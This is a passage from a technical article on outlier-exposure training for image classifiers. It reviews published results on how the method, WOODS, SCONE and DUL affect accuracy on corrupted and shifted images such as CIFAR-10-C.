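| Outliers from held-out classes of the same dataset | +0.9 and +6.5 | 1 | coincided with other class counts and networks |
| Uniform target instead of the true label on hard images | 0 to +1.5 | 1 | nearly isolated |
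| Confidence term added for labelled images | −1.1 and −1.9 | 1 | isolated, apart from the tuning of weights |
| Larger λ | failed training in one case, no error curve | 1 | coincided with a high learning rate |
| More classes | larger rise in points, often smaller in proportion | 2 | coincided with fewer images per class |
| Rare classes | a rise predicted, not measured | 0 | not tested |
| Contradictory gradient removed | −1.7 | 1 | coincided with separate outputs |
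| False likelihood removed | +0.2, within chance | 1 | isolated |
| Distribution shift removed | −5.9 | 1 | coincided with a stronger pull on labelled images |

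## Accuracy on corrupted and shifted images

Outlier training can leave a classifier's test error unchanged and still make it much worse at recognising blurred cats. The uniform target is harmless for an ideal classifier on ordinary test images because the labels still favour the right class wherever those images occur. But an ordinary training set has few or no blurred cats, so there are no labels to offset the uniform target on them. If the outliers include similar images, the ideal output on those images is uniform. Plain training doesn't determine the output on such images, and a real network trained on sharp cats usually recognises blurred ones too. Outlier training can make the network uncertain about them because they look unfamiliar.

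Lower confidence on a blurred image does not necessarily make the label wrong. Suppose "cat" scores 1 higher than "dog" on a sharp image of a cat, and blur reduces that lead by 0.5. The network still labels the image "cat". If outlier training divides the remaining lead of 0.5 by four, the lead is 0.125 and the label is still right. If training instead shrinks only the original lead, to 0.25, and blur still reduces it by 0.5, the network labels the image "dog". Confidence is low in both cases, so the wrong labels have to be counted to tell whether accuracy has fallen.

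### Losses with ordinary photographs as outliers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure, three times each. The outliers were TIN-597, the ImageNet photographs that OpenOOD v1.5 used for CIFAR. Training lasted 100 epochs with λ = 0.5, and each batch had 128 labelled images and 256 outliers.

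They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to CIFAR-10 images, and on photographs of CIFAR-10's classes from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. STL-10's photographs, many of CINIC-10's, and the outliers all come from ImageNet. The network may therefore have learned to assign low confidence to any image that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, even if it shows one of CIFAR-10's classes.

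Li and colleagues also call the loss of accuracy on ordinary test images significant, but their discussion doesn't give its size. OpenOOD v1.5 is a close comparison, because Li and colleagues adapted its code and used the same network, outliers and number of epochs. The CIFAR-10 error rose by 0.4 points in OpenOOD v1.5, so they could mean a loss of that size.

The near-zero accuracy losses in other papers mostly come from fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with TIN-597 for 20 epochs, the test error rose by only 0.17 points. But Hendrycks and colleagues found with Tiny Images that training from scratch doesn't always raise the test error.

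The losses on shifted images were much larger. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the test images and compared Outlier Exposure with plain training, over five runs for CIFAR and three for ImageNet-200. None of the outliers had added noise. Each cell gives the error with plain training, then with Outlier Exposure:

| Training images | Outliers | Ordinary test images | Noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
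| CIFAR-10 | all ImageNet classes | 3.89% → 3.96% | 12.65% → 27.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 3.89% → 4.06% | 12.65% → 19.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | all ImageNet classes | 19.01% → 19.79% | 44.05% → 54.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 19.01% → 19.85% | 44.05% → 53.75% |
| ImageNet-200 | other ImageNet classes | 14.85% → 15.08% | 25.16% → 25.25% |

With TIN-597 on CIFAR-10, the rise in error on noisy images is about 17 times its standard error across runs. Using all ImageNet classes instead doubled the rise. That set includes cats, dogs and trucks, so using it lowers confidence on photographs of CIFAR-10 classes from another source. On CIFAR-100, however, the two sets raised error by almost the same amount.

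The same paper measures how energy training changes the output's uncertainty on shifted images. This change poorly predicts the number of wrong labels. With TIN-597 on CIFAR-10, the average entropy rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, out of a maximum of 2.30, but the error on noisy images rose from 12.65% to 16.33%. On CIFAR-100, TIN-597 raised the entropy from 0.92 to 1.15 and the error by 6 points. The full ImageNet set raised the entropy much more, to 3.39, but raised the error by a similar amount, 8 points.

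### What the outliers look like

Errors for single corruptions give a clue to what the networks learn. These are for CIFAR-10 with Outlier Exposure:

| Corruption | Plain | All ImageNet classes | TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 18.6% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Glass blur | 42.4% | 82.0% | 52.0% |
| Impulse noise | 44.1% | 70.9% | 56.5% |
| Defocus blur | 15.6% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| Brightness | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
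| Contrast | 18.2% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |

JPEG compression more than doubles the error with TIN-597 but barely changes it with all ImageNet classes. The same happens on CIFAR-100, where the error goes from 44.9% to 62.9% with TIN-597 but only to 48.8% with all ImageNet classes. Both collections come from ImageNet, so the cause may be how the images were shrunk and saved. If the TIN-597 images have compression artefacts that CIFAR images lack, a network can use those artefacts to recognise outliers, and it will then be unsure about compressed CIFAR images. Compressing the labelled images in the same way before training would test this.

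The ImageNet-200 result fits the same explanation. Its outliers come from the same collection as its training images, so the network can't use file quality to tell them apart and has to rely on what the pictures show. Its average error over 15 corruptions fell slightly, from 57.9% to 57.1%. But Outlier Exposure hardly improved detection there either, so the outlier term may have changed this network very little. With a threshold that accepts 95% of real test images, the share of strange images that passed fell only from 58.2% to 53.6%.

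Changing λ gives a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with several values, using all ImageNet classes as outliers:

| λ | Error on noisy images | Strange images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% |
| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% |
| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% |

The starting error is lower than in their main results, which should use the same settings, and they give no spread, so the exact values are doubtful. The trend is clear, though. A λ of 0.0005 brings most of the gain in detection and almost half of the extra errors. Raising λ from there to 0.5 improves detection by less than three points and adds five points of error. A researcher who picks λ by checking accuracy on ordinary validation images would miss the extra errors, because the test error in the main results barely changed at λ = 0.5.

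### Shifted images among the outliers

The loss is larger still when the outliers include shifted images of the known classes. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, studied this case because a camera in use collects all kinds of images without labels. In their main experiment, half of the unlabelled images were CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, a tenth were strange images such as house numbers, and the rest were clean CIFAR-10 pictures. (The caption of the main results swaps the first two shares, but the same numbers appear elsewhere in the paper with the shares given here.)

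Outlier Exposure on this mixture, with house numbers as the strange images, raised the error on noisy images from 24.95% to 62.39%. The ordinary test error rose only from 5.16% to 5.32%, or 16 more mistakes. The clean images in the mixture also had a uniform target, but labelled images of the same kind counteracted it. The noisy images had no labelled counterparts, so an ideal classifier would give a uniform output on them and do no better than chance, a 90% error. The network's lower error shows that it was still far from the uniform output that would minimize the loss on these images.

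Bai and colleagues also varied the share of noisy pictures. They did so with WOODS, the method that limits the classification loss on labelled images, and with their own method, SCONE:

| Noisy share of the unlabelled images | WOODS: error on noisy images | Strange images that pass | SCONE: error on noisy images | Strange images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.6% | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
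| 10% | 26.4% | 1.5% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 2.2% | 19.3% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 47.2% | 1.8% | 13.8% | 13.7% |

Without noisy images in the mixture, neither method did worse than plain training. House numbers look nothing like noisy photos of frogs, so learning to detect them need not affect how a model classifies the frogs. As the share of noisy images grew to half, WOODS's error on such images doubled, while its ordinary test error stayed near 5%. WOODS limits errors on the labelled images, which protects accuracy only on images similar to them.

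The damage also depended on the type of corruption. With fog or brightness changes instead of noise, WOODS had an error of about 5%, close to its ordinary test error, but with glass blur the error was 62%. Training on labelled images seems to help the classifier with corrupted images that still resemble them.

An MNIST experiment used images of clothing as the strange images and corrupted digits as the shifted ones. WOODS had a slightly lower error than SCONE on ordinary digits (2.12% against 2.21%) but more than three times the error on corrupted digits (11.9% against 3.5%). The experiment did not include a network with ordinary training, so how much WOODS itself raised the error is unknown.

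### Keeping a margin around the labelled images

SCONE changes one condition in WOODS. Both methods use the energy $E = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is low when at least one logit is large, and treat an image as strange if its energy is above zero. Both train the classifier to put as many unlabelled images as possible above zero. WOODS also requires nearly all labelled images to stay below zero, which leaves the boundary close to them and their noisy versions on the wrong side. SCONE instead requires the labelled images to have an energy below a negative number η, so the boundary has to lie further from them.

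Bai and colleagues prove that this can protect shifted images when there are two classes. Let g be the gap between the logits, with the logits at g/2 and −g/2. An energy below η then implies

$$|g| > -2\eta - 2\log 2 .$$

Suppose every shifted image is within distance δ of a labelled image of its class, measured in a fixed set of features, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every labelled image is classified correctly and meets the margin, every shifted image is also classified correctly whenever η < −log 2 − Lδ/2. With L = 2 and δ = 3, an η below −3.69 is enough. At η = −10, the gap on labelled images is at least 18.6, and a shift can reduce it by at most 6.

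The weak point of the guarantee is its dependence on L. Multiplying all logits by ten lowers the energy of confidently labelled images without changing any predicted label, but it also multiplies L by ten, so the guarantee does not necessarily improve. A margin helps only if training widens the gaps without making the function correspondingly steeper, and SCONE does not explicitly limit steepness.

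With half of the unlabelled images noisy, moving the margin η from 0 to −10 cut the error on noisy images from 47.2% to 15.3%, compared with 24.95% for plain training. It also raised the share of strange images that went undetected from 2.1% to 10.9%. Exposure to the noise probably accounts for part of the gain in accuracy, since SCONE trained on this kind of noise and the plain network did not, and there was hardly any gain when the unlabelled mixture contained no noisy images.

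SCONE also protects accuracy less when training includes no shifted images and the outliers are varied photographs. In the 2024 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, its error on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 21.2% with all ImageNet classes as outliers and 15.3% with TIN-597, compared with 12.65% for plain training.

### Leaving the class probabilities alone

Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), which separates the measure of how unfamiliar an image is from the class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class k, and the probability of that class is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of the outputs for all classes. The outputs (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the larger sum indicates more certainty about these probabilities. On outliers, DUL raises the uncertainty about the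 probabilities and penalises changes to the probabilities.

With TIN-597 on CIFAR-10, DUL had an ordinary test error of 3.94%. Its error on noisy images was 12.07%, slightly below that of plain training, but its average error across the 15 corruptions was 24.1%, half a percentage point above plain training. DUL failed to flag 6.9% of strange images, compared with 11.6% for Outlier Exposure and 42.0% for the plain network.

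DUL doesn't show that a network can lower its confidence on outliers without losing accuracy under shift, because it is designed to leave that confidence unchanged. Its fine-tuning also used one-twentieth of Outlier Exposure's learning rate, which by itself would preserve more of the original network. Adding DUL's penalty to Outlier Exposure, with all ImageNet classes as outliers, reduced the error on noisy images from 27.43% to 12.59%. But the share of strange images that passed rose from 6.6% to 29.6%, so the penalty restored accuracy by undoing much of what the uniform target had achieved. The accuracy gain contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion that this combination doesn't improve accuracy substantially.

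A correct label is of little use if the system then rejects the image as unusual. DUL's measure of how unusual an image is rises steadily as noise increases, and Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy on all noisy images without reporting how many a threshold would reject. A plain classifier with a separate detector could have the same problem. Bai and colleagues give a rough indication of the rejection rate for SCONE. Without a margin, the network flagged 58% of all images in a held-out mixture with 10% house numbers and 50% noisy pictures, so it must have rejected most of the noisy ones. With the margin set to η = −10, it flagged 17%.
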